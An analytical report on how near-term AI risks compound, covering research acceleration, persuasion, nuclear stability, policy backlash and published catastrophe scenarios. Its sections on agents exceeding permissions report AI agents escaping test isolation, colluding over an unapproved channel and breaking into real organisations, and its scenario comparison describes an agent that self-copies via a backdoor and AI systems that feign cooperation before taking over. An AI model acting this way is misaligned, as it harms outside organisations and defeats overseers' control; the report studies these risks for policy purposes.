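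Harms that tend to happen at the same time are worse on average if they do extra damage when they coincide. Suppose two harms each have a 10% chance of happening and would each do 10 units of damage. Without any extra damage, the average total is 2 units, whether the harms are independent or always happen together. Now suppose the response breaks down when both happen, which adds another 10 units. The average rises to 2.1 if the harms are independent, because they then coincide only 1% of the time, and to 3 if they always happen together.

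*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also separates harms that have a common cause from harms that cause one another. If a bank and a hospital both rely on the same AI model, one flaw could stop both, although neither failure caused the other. The remedy is to use different suppliers. If instead the hospital fails because the bank can't process its payments, a second AI supplier won't help, but a cash reserve might.

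### Why correction would have to fail

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that predictions about concentrated power must explain why correction would fail. Because people usually try to repair damage, that requirement is useful for predictions about every kind of compounding harm. The paper observes that feedback can reduce a disruption as well as enlarge it, and that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all became safer as institutions learned. That history shows that AI institutions could adapt, but not that they would do so in time.

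The four mechanisms that Bales describes only partly meet this demand. They explain why a society might respond slowly or badly, but not why it would fail permanently. Hospitals regain some capacity when a wave of infections passes. Unrest can lead to reform as well as to a coup, and voters can remove leaders who ignored their problems. People who distrust every newspaper will still notice harms they experience directly, such as losing their jobs.

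Concentrated power best explains why a failure would last, because those who hold the power can benefit from the damage and stop others from repairing it. Bales imagines one path to catastrophe in which a small group has privileged access to AI, automated armies and surveillance. Disinformation and weak institutions prevent anyone from intervening early, and the group then uses its power to gain more. In other paths, competing organisations hand most of their decisions to AI, or AI systems seize control of an already weakened society. He tentatively suggests putting particular effort into preventing power concentration and protecting people's ability to think and act together.

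Some catastrophes can happen even if correction fails only temporarily. A government might recover fully from six months of paralysis, but it could not undo a pandemic that killed a million people during those months. A short overlap between two crises can therefore be enough to cause mass deaths, while a loss of freedom requires a lasting failure and someone strong enough to sustain it.

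## What else could make the near term worse

Five other conditions could make the four risks worse. Fast change makes crises more likely to overlap, and damaged public knowledge makes them harder to recover from because people can't agree about what is happening. The other three are AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) that exceed their permissions, instability between nuclear powers, and sudden swings in policy or investment.

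| Factor | Main effect | Risk it worsens most | Evidence so far | Possible offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Raises probability | Weak governance | Fairly good for faster progress, weak for runaway progress | Rules prepared in advance |
| Agents exceeding permissions | Raises probability and size | Weapons, especially cyberattacks | Real break-ins, limited reported harm | Narrow access, independent monitoring |
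| Damaged public knowledge | Makes recovery harder | Power concentration | Strong in experiments, weak in elections | Trusted sources, AI fact-checking |
| Nuclear instability | Raises size | Weak governance | Mostly reasoning | Forces that can survive an attack |
| Backlash and policy swings | Makes recovery harder | Inequality | Cancelled projects, past recessions | Narrow rules, early help for workers |

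The "main effect" and "worsens most" columns are judgements, because nobody has measured these factors against one another.

### Speed of change

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a few years could bring decades' worth of new problems because AI could speed up research. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold a year, because developers make models of a given ability ten times as efficient and run them on 2.5 times as much computing power each year. This growth hardly matters while AI does little useful research, but if AI ever did as much as all human researchers, it would soon do far more.

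Technology wouldn't speed up in proportion to research, because researchers duplicate one another's work and use up the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects using estimates from past economic growth. In their model, technology's long-run growth rate is the growth rate of research times 0.75, divided by 2.4. Research growth of 4% a year therefore gives technological growth of 1.25%. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research would have to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year. After ten years, the world would be doing about 620 times as much research (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰).

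They raise this requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research grows fivefold a year, or almost 10 million times in a decade. They conclude that a century of progress in ten years is more likely than not. But those ten years begin only when AI matches human researchers. They think this is likely within two decades and could happen well within one, so the next five to ten years might include only the start of the acceleration, or none of it.

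The conclusion is less secure than the wide margin between 10,000 and 10 million makes it look. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and must wait for one experiment to finish before starting the next. Ten million times as much research would then speed up technological progress only a little more than tenfold, even if discoveries never got harder to make. They accept that the case is no longer clear under those assumptions.

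"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses a thought experiment to show how this speed could affect decisions: the past century happens ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. Fixed schedules can also delay decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

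### Whether progress is speeding up

The best outside evidence that AI progress has already sped up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but considered this figure very uncertain.

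Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. METR also cautioned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. It added that the estimate rests on tasks whose results are easy to check.

Commentators disagree widely about how quickly AI will advance. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict such forecasts. He reports that the length of research task OpenAI's systems complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly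 between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied.

Much of this disagreement could come from the difference between tests and real work. METR's chart tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people take. The original 2025 version showed this length doubling about every seven months, but recently it has doubled in closer to four. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A model that writes excellent code but can't choose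 a worthwhile experiment could speed up AI research a great deal without taking it over.

Faster progress also doesn't necessarily sustain itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier. After Xerox released the first successful plain-paper copier in 1959, its own engineers could work slightly faster on the next one, but the effect faded almost at once.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. They measure AI's abilities with an index from Epoch AI. They estimate that a model gains one point when its algorithms become about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research. Progress can therefore keep speeding up only if each one-point gain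 makes research at least about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's best models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and in a spring 2026 survey, its engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of roughly 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

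But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each extra point is probably rising. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated the speed-up from the newest model at up to twelvefold. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one employee can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much. Self-sustaining acceleration probably hasn't begun, but these estimates are too rough to rule it out within ten years. A shortage of computing power, good data or human judgement could limit it.

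Even without runaway progress, the present pace is a problem for governments. If a government takes three years to write a rule and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the longest of those tasks will be 512 times as long when the rule takes effect as when drafting began. If the length doubles every eight months, they will still be about 23 times as long. Speed therefore makes the other harms more likely, and it worsens weak international governance most, because treaties usually take even longer than national laws. It can also enlarge a leading developer's advantage before anyone has agreed on how to check it.

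Governments can partly offset this by preparing rules in advance that take effect when a model passes a specified test. They could also decide now who has the authority to act in an AI emergency. Test-based rules need good tests, though, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

### AI agents that exceed their permissions

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their cyber abilities. METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test would score them.

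Anthropic has had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations since April, during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

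OpenAI reported a smaller incident in September, in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

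The reported harm is far below the Delphi threshold for a catastrophe. But the incidents happened at two of the best-resourced developers, under test conditions, and some of the agents reached real organisations before anyone stopped them. Newer models may also exceed their instructions more often. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with some of its safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). One simulation can't establish a trend, but the result suggests that more capable agents don't automatically follow their instructions more closely.

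### Why misalignment matters without a takeover

These agents were misaligned, which means they pursued something other than what their developers intended. People often discuss misalignment as a route to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity. Many analysts think a takeover is unlikely in the next ten years, or at all. They still have reason to worry about misalignment, because a misaligned agent could shut down a hospital's computers without trying to take over.

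*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI can become hard to control without surpassing people at everything, if enough copies are in use or if they make important decisions. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one of every 100,000 tasks. A million agents each doing ten tasks a day would produce 100 violations a day. If the next generation of agents is 20% less likely to exceed its permissions but people give it ten times as many tasks, there will be 800 violations a day, even though alignment has improved.

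Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may cut corners or ignore an obvious limit, but its actions still relate to the task, and it doesn't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. Barak argues that this makes AI systems useful for monitoring one another, because a model told to do a job and a model told to check the work won't conspire. Two monitors that each catch 90% of violations will together catch 99% if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same violations.

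METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack support Barak's description in one respect, since the agents seem to have been trying to understand their test better. But hundreds of them also cooperated in something nobody had authorised, which is a reason to doubt that monitors will always fail independently. However, the agents were working on similar tasks, and a monitor with different instructions might have reported them. Developers can test whether their monitors will report copies of themselves.

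Barak doesn't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme, meaning pretend to do a task while pursuing a hidden goal. He is also concerned about AI that helps to build its successors. He expects misalignment in that process either to shrink or to grow with each improvement, and he thinks developers can make it shrink if they invest enough. Rapid progress would leave them less time to notice if it were growing.

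Misaligned agents worsen the weapons risk most, because a cyberattack can then happen without any person deciding to attack. They can make an attack larger as well as more likely, since hundreds of agents can work at once. Developers can reduce the danger by giving each agent access only to the systems its task requires, using monitors from more than one supplier, and checking test environments before connecting anything to the internet. The last precaution is basic, but the Anthropic incidents suggest that even specialists sometimes get it wrong.

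### Damaged public knowledge

Damaged public knowledge mainly makes recovery harder, because voters are unlikely to repair a harm if half of them don't believe it exists. It worsens power concentration most, because rulers can avoid checks more easily when nobody agrees on what they have done. Saeri and colleagues report that the Delphi panel also considered information one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, along with finance and national security.

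In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). Skilled opponents were a good choice, because AI might look impressive beside amateurs. The donations were real, which makes them better evidence than survey answers, because people can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

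An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites, found a much smaller advantage, with leading models writing only slightly more persuasive political messages than people did. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount. If that pattern holds, making models more persuasive by building bigger ones will become increasingly expensive. Developers could still improve persuasion by other means, such as training models specifically for it.

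The June study is a preprint, so other researchers may not have reviewed it yet. It also doesn't show that AI can decide an election. Participants in a study have agreed to pay attention, while many voters ignore political messages. If one candidate leads by 100,000 votes, an opponent who relies on persuasion has to convert just over 50,000 of the leader's voters. If one conversation in 50 changes a vote, that takes about 2.5 million conversations. AI could hold that many cheaply, but it would have to find willing listeners, and the leading candidate could use AI too.

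Evidence that AI deception has changed the results of actual elections is weak. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in 2023, a fake recording spread online in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has been able to separate the recording's effect from other influences on the close race. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases of AI use in elections around the world. Half involved no intention to deceive, and people could have produced much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

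These cases give little reason to think that AI has already decided a major election. They are less reassuring about the next ten years, because they date from 2023 and 2024, when models were less capable. A small effect could also decide a close election, and it would be very hard to detect.

AI could damage public knowledge without persuading anyone of anything false. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who know how well AI can argue may become stubborn and reject good arguments along with bad ones. A politician caught on video taking a bribe can claim it's a deepfake, and supporters now have a plausible reason to believe that. The public could then reject evidence of a real emergency, even if people are rarely fooled.

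AI can also help people who doubt a claim by finding its original source, which most people never had time to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive, though they also expect serious harms. Much depends on whether people already have a source they trust. News organisations can attach records to their photographs that show where and when they were taken, and health ministries can build a reputation for admitting mistakes. Both take years to earn trust, so it would be wise to begin before an emergency.

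### Fear of a nuclear first strike

A country with nuclear weapons deters an attack by making sure some of them would survive it, so many countries hide missiles on submarines or move them on trucks. If AI could find these weapons, an attacker might hope to destroy them all before the other side could retaliate. Better missile defences could have a similar effect by stopping the few that survived. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country which expected its rival to gain such a defence could feel pressure to strike first, while its own missiles could still get through. Barak also lists this fear among his destabilising conditions.

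There are good technical reasons to doubt that AI could make a first strike safe within ten years. Submarines are hard to detect because radar and light don't travel far through seawater, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. AI can pick out faint signals that human analysts would miss, but only if those signals reach a sensor. Navies would have to place far more sensors across the oceans, which is slow and hard to conceal.

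An attacker would also have to find nearly everything at the same time. If a country had four missile submarines at sea and an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all four would be only 66%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives, and a single large submarine can carry 20 or more nuclear missiles. This calculation assumes the four chances are independent, which they would not be if a breakthrough in detection exposed all the submarines at once, as governments fear.

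Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see than submarines, but they can move after a satellite has photographed them. Suppose analysts need 20 minutes to find a launcher in an image and a missile then needs 30 minutes to reach it. At 50 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within about 42 kilometres, an area of roughly 5,500 square kilometres. AI that analysed the image instantly would cut the area to about 2,000 square kilometres, which is still far too large for one warhead. The attacker would need to track the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight, while the defender used tunnels, decoys and bad weather to hide it.

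Missile defences face a similar problem with numbers. An attack that destroyed 95% of a rival's 1,500 warheads would leave 75. A defence that stopped 90% of those would let seven or eight through, enough to destroy several cities. The rival could also build more warheads or add cheap decoys. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before relying on it, and AI trained on exercises might fail against tactics the exercises didn't include.

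In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argued that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it actually does. A country that believed AI had exposed its submarines might plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack, or let junior commanders fire without approval. Either policy would make an accidental war more likely, even if the submarines were safe.

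A deliberate first strike caused by AI therefore seems unlikely over the next ten years, but the harm would be enormous. Fear of such a strike worsens weak international governance more than it worsens the other three risks, because a country that thinks its weapons are vulnerable will be especially unwilling to let foreign inspectors near its military computers. Governments can reduce the danger by protecting their own retaliatory forces, so that a false alarm doesn't force them to decide within minutes whether to launch. They could also agree not to follow one another's missile submarines too closely, although the submarines' secrecy would make this hard to verify.

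### Backlash and policy swings

People who lose work to AI, or who live beside a noisy data centre, can turn against the technology quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that at least 20 US data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. Residents may have good reasons to object, such as higher electricity prices. But if there are too few data centres, developers can reserve scarce computing power for the customers who pay most, and a hospital or a small business might lose access to good AI while large companies keep it.

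Governments can also change direction suddenly. The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI, but Cunningham and colleagues treat its later reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason to take political barriers more seriously. On Windows on Theory, Barak worries that governments could swing between using AI everywhere and restricting it in response to popular anger. In the worst case, they could keep AI out of health care and self-driving cars while rushing it into autonomous weapons, because voters can see and object to the everyday uses, while weapons programmes are mostly secret.

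An abrupt restriction on AI could do harm even if the law behind it were sensible. Suppose half of a country's small businesses used AI to monitor their networks, and after a frightening incident the government banned the models they depended on with a week's notice. Criminals who had already downloaded open-weight models would keep using them, and the businesses would no longer have security staff to replace the AI. A ban with a year's notice and an exception for defensive use might make everyone safer.

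A fall in investment could cause a swing without any change in the law. Outside investors fund much of AI development, so developers' budgets depend more on expected profits than on current income. Those profits could fall short. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, as Newsroom America notes, so a fall in AI companies' value could now affect ordinary savers directly.

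The damage would depend on how much of the economy relied on AI spending. If building data centres made up 2% of a country's output and this spending fell by half, output would drop by about 1% directly, or by less if the country imported most of the equipment. Builders and suppliers would then spend less, and falling share prices could make other people cut back. Together, these effects could turn a weak year into a recession.

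A crash would probably reduce the danger from rapid AI progress by slowing development, but it wouldn't make existing models disappear, and it could speed up their use at work. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that most of the loss of routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s happened around recessions, when firms cut staff whom they later didn't replace. If the same thing happened with AI, the workers most exposed to automation would lose their jobs just as tax revenue fell and other employers stopped hiring.

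A government short of money could make a similar mistake. It might dismiss a fifth of the officials who decide benefit claims and install an AI system within three months. If the system then wrongly rejected thousands of people, the experienced staff who could have corrected its decisions would be gone. A policy swing like this makes recovery harder. Its worst effect is on inequality, because people without savings are less able to wait for the government to fix the mistake.

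The best protection is to make policy less dependent on the latest shock. Barak recommends narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks. Governments could also set up wage insurance or retraining before layoffs begin, and require data-centre owners to pay for the extra power supplies they need. These measures would be useful in a boom or a crash, so they don't require an accurate forecast of how fast AI will improve. But they would be hard to get through a legislature, because voters would have to pay for protection against a loss that may never come.

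## Published scenarios of a bad outcome, compared

Some published scenarios describe, step by step, how AI could lead to a very bad outcome. We can check whether each step gives people a reason to take the next one, but we can't use the scenarios to estimate how likely such an outcome is. Three sets are detailed enough to check this way: Barak's "hot mess" from July 2026, ten endings by a European think tank, and Kasirzadeh's imagined world of 2040.

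### Barak's "hot mess"

On Windows on Theory, Barak sorts bad outcomes into five families, which can overlap:

- Catastrophic misuse: people use AI to carry out a devastating attack.
- Loss of control: AI systems disempower people or harm them on a large scale.
- Concentration of power: a few people take over a democracy, either through extreme wealth or by turning the state authoritarian.
- Geopolitical shift: authoritarian countries gain control or great influence over democracies.
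- "Hot mess": many smaller problems combine, and nobody can point to a single cause.

He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will be through a "hot mess", his catch-all for outcomes that don't fit the other families. The guess is less bold than it sounds because the category is defined this way. He compares a hot mess to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

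Barak gives a rough outline of how it could happen:

1. Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not, so public opinion turns against it.
2. Developers build data centres more slowly, and computing power becomes scarce.
3. AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which widens inequality.
4. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage.
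5. The US government panics and stops companies from releasing new models to the public. It also wants the computing power for itself.
6. Only AI companies and national security agencies now use the best models. Rumours spread about what these models can do, especially after one or two of them act in the outside world without permission.
7. China stops releasing open-weight models and starts a secret programme of its own.
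8. One side comes to believe that AI and robotics have given it a large but temporary advantage, and is tempted to strike first.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in early 2026, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations during tests. But the White House accord of September 2026 leaves companies free to release new models, and the Chinese company Z.ai released a powerful open-weight model in August.

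The step from a limited attack to a ban on all new models is doubtful, because a government could instead restrict just the abilities that the attackers used. The last step is even weaker, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew that this advantage might not last.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

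The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings, and uses invented companies such as FrontierAI and OmniAI in place of real ones. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build the most advanced systems. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, caution that these two axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position on them is approximate. Some scenarios fall between the extremes, with five large companies or two rival governments in control.

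| Scenario | Pace | Who controls the best AI | Better ending | Worse ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Many developers | A bright winter (2029): AI shares crash, but cheap and useful AI spreads | Decentralised mayhem (2029): hackers exploit an open-weight model |
| Big AI | Gradual | Five US companies | The agent economy (2028): Europe builds a competitive alternative | Silicon blackmail (2028): US companies cut off Europe |
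| Diplomacy | Fast | A few companies under government limits | Licensed utopia (2032): a treaty makes AI safer and shares some of its profits | Unstable pause (2031): the US and China resume their race |
| Arms race | Fast | The US and Chinese governments | Multipolar world (2029): inspectors watch over a fragile truce | Hot war (2028): China invades Taiwan |
| Take-off | Fast | Two leading developers, with some open-weight releases | The cognitive revolution (2032): AI brings abundance and people lose influence | Loss of control (2032): AI systems take over |

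The two endings of each scenario share a beginning, so comparing them shows what makes the difference.

In Plateau, the outcome is worse if a huge training run succeeds. FrontierAI uses five times as much computing power for the run as any public model has needed. If the run disappoints, investors leave and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, rivals learn the method, and OmniAI releases an open-weight model of similar ability. In December 2027, a research group removes the model's safeguards without making it any less capable. Ransomware then paralyses shops, delivery networks and city governments. The United States, the EU and China eventually ban the open release of large models, but nobody can recall the existing copies, and small businesses have to buy protection from AI companies.

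Real events suggest that the middle of this scenario is plausible but that the mayhem doesn't necessarily follow. Testers have already got past the safeguards of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, yet in early autumn 2026 Lambert thought little had visibly changed since its release.

The Big AI endings depend on whether Europe has another supplier. In both, the US government restricts large open-weight models after a wave of deepfakes. In "The agent economy", a European company trains a competitive model on European computers, and only one of the five leading US companies leaves the EU. In "Silicon blackmail", the US order also applies to cloud providers abroad, and Europe has no good alternative. When the European Commission refuses to weaken its rules, the US companies suspend their services across the EU.

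*Diplomacy* begins in late 2027, when a user tells FrontierAI's agent, Nova, to make quick money by trading cryptocurrency. Nova uses a backdoor it had built earlier into the company's systems, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft. The accident leads to closer international cooperation on safety. In 2029, after another company warns that its newest model could help terrorists make a bioweapon, the US and Chinese governments agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, but both allow development to continue in private.

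In "Licensed utopia", researchers then find a reliable way to detect deception inside a model, which makes a treaty possible. Licensed companies pay a 25% tax, and the treaty countries share the revenue. In "Unstable pause", safety research falls behind, partly because outside researchers can't study unreleased models. In 2031, the US government lets FrontierAI run research agents in classified data centres, and China does the same within days. The story stops there, before any disaster. The two endings differ more because of the discovery about detecting deception than because of diplomatic skill.

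The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembled the Nova incident in the story and happened more than a year earlier. Two months after the break-in, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which is far less than the limits on releases in the story.

In "Arms race", the US government secretly brings three AI companies into one military project in 2026. China combines its own companies and steals American models in 2027. The United States responds by cutting off China's access to chip-making equipment and later sabotages the power supply of China's main AI site. By mid-2028, China's leaders fear that American AI will soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons. China's president proposes that both countries pause military AI and links the offer to Taiwan. The US government refuses because neither side could verify a pause.

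In "Hot war", China invades Taiwan a month later. Largely automated command systems retaliate within seconds, and China strikes American data centres. The United States warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike, and the story stops. In "Multipolar world", China blockades Taiwan instead and threatens nuclear action. The US president offers concessions, and outside inspectors begin to monitor data centres and chip factories. Both endings follow from the same rivalry and fear, so the arms race alone doesn't determine whether there is a war.

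The Take-off endings differ in whether the AI systems share human goals. Two leading developers, one American and one Chinese, hand most of their research to AI. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations, and people mostly approve their recommendations. In the "Loss of control" ending, the systems have only pretended to cooperate. Small drones kill dozens of political and business leaders in early 2032, and the rival AI systems build a joint successor that takes over the world. It keeps people comfortable but confined, and by 2196 only 220 million remain.

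Barak discusses two other takeover stories. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that escapes and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. In *AI 2027*, each AI system helps to build the next, until one deliberately makes its successor even less loyal to people. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden leap in ability. He can't rule it out, but he expects warning signs. "Loss of control" is closer to *AI 2027*, but its warning signs come early and the company's executives dismiss them.

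### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh sets her story in 2040, beyond the next ten years, although the damage builds up from the late 2020s. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have tried a basic income, but companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one, with separate technology and finance. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe, and constant surveillance has made them afraid to speak openly.

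One published scenario begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Blackouts stop essential services, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and those who distrust official information are harder to calm. Faulty AI systems spread the disruption to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

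Kasirzadeh says that recovery would be extremely difficult and that permanent collapse is possible. These claims are hard to judge because she doesn't say how long the blackouts last. A week without power would be terrible, but most countries would probably recover, whereas a year without it could destroy food and water supplies. The other continents might be able to send equipment and engineers, unless the blocs refused to cooperate.

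### The stories side by side

The comparison below leaves out "Unstable pause", which ends before anything terrible happens.

| | Hot mess | Decentralised mayhem | Silicon blackmail | Hot war | Loss of control | Perfect storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 5–10 years | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 |
| Who holds power | Two governments and their AI companies | No single group | Five US companies | Two governments | AI systems | Two blocs and a few companies |
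| Power concentration | Keeps the race secret | No part | Main cause | Keeps the race secret | Background | Background |
| Inequality | Starts the backlash | Leaves small firms exposed | A result | Background | Background | Fuels unrest |
| Weak governance | Allows the race | Lets attackers escape | Leaves Europe exposed | Blocks a pause | Hurries development | Blocks a joint response |
| Weapons | Cause the panic | Main cause | No part | Motive for war | Near miss | Start the collapse |
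| Trigger | Belief in a temporary lead | Hackers remove safeguards | Europe refuses to weaken its rules | The US refuses a pause | AI systems kill leaders | Attack on power grids |
| Recovery | Depends on the war | Likely | Possible but slow | Depends on nuclear escalation | No | Doubtful |

### Removing one risk at a time

A simple way to find the important risks in a scenario is to remove one, keep everything else the same, and check whether the bad outcome still follows.

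Most of the scenarios would end the same way without inequality. The hot mess scenario would have no job losses or shortage of computing power, but the terrorist attack could still frighten the US government into restricting models. Layoffs are part of the background to "Hot war", and removing them wouldn't change either president's decision. In "Silicon blackmail", inequality mainly results from what the companies do. Inequality matters most in the perfect storm scenario, because people with secure incomes would be less likely to riot when the power failed.

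"Decentralised mayhem" is about cyberattacks, so it requires weapons. In the hot mess and perfect storm scenarios, another shock could replace the attack. For example, an escaped AI agent might cause the same panic as a terrorist group, and a severe solar storm could damage power grids. In "Hot war", fear of American military AI makes China act sooner, but its government was already preparing to invade Taiwan in 2029.

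The most dramatic weapon in the ten endings is an engineered virus, but neither ending of its scenario depends on the attack. During Take-off, terrorists use an open-weight model to design the virus and release it at an airport. A few people die before a lockdown stops the outbreak, and governments tighten laboratory security.

Power concentration is essential to "Silicon blackmail", because the threat fails in the better Big AI ending, where there is one more good supplier. In the hot mess and "Hot war", power concentration matters because it allows secrecy. If legislatures and outside experts could examine both countries' programmes, each government would know more about its rival and neither leader could easily order an attack alone. Even then, they might still go to war, since governments with strong legislatures have started wars too. Removing power concentration wouldn't help in "Decentralised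 mayhem", where no small group is in control.

The scenarios depend more on weak governance than on any other risk. If both sides could verify and enforce an agreement, the secret race in the "hot mess" would be hard to sustain, and the United States would lose its reason for refusing China's pause. With stronger governance, countries in the "perfect storm" could restore one another's power grids. The main exception is "Decentralised mayhem", which a US law alone might have prevented because the company that releases the model is American.

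This result partly reflects how much the test assumes in each case. Removing weak governance means assuming that rival states have agreed on rules, can check compliance and will punish cheating, which would solve much of the problem at once. Removing job losses means assuming only a healthier labour market. Weak governance also does its damage mainly by letting other harms grow, so it couldn't produce any of these endings alone.

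The test also underestimates risks that make a step more likely without being necessary for it. For example, angry voters could make a government more likely to panic after an attack, though it might have panicked without them. "Loss of control" depends mainly on misaligned AI, which isn't one of the four risks. Better governance would give researchers more time to solve that problem, but they might still fail.

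### Whether a centralised or a decentralised world fares worse

Which scenario is worst depends on whether "worst" means the most immediate harm or the harm that is hardest to put right. "Decentralised mayhem" has frequent attacks and billions of dollars in damage, but governments and businesses have better defences within two years. The centralised world of "Silicon blackmail" has no attacks on that scale, but Europe would need years to build the chips, data centres and software that could free it from the American companies.

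A full-scale version of "Hot war" would probably cause the most deaths. In that scenario, AI development is centralised within each country, but no authority stands above the two governments. This combines some of the disadvantages of centralised and decentralised development, because a few leaders can act in secret and each government still fears the other.

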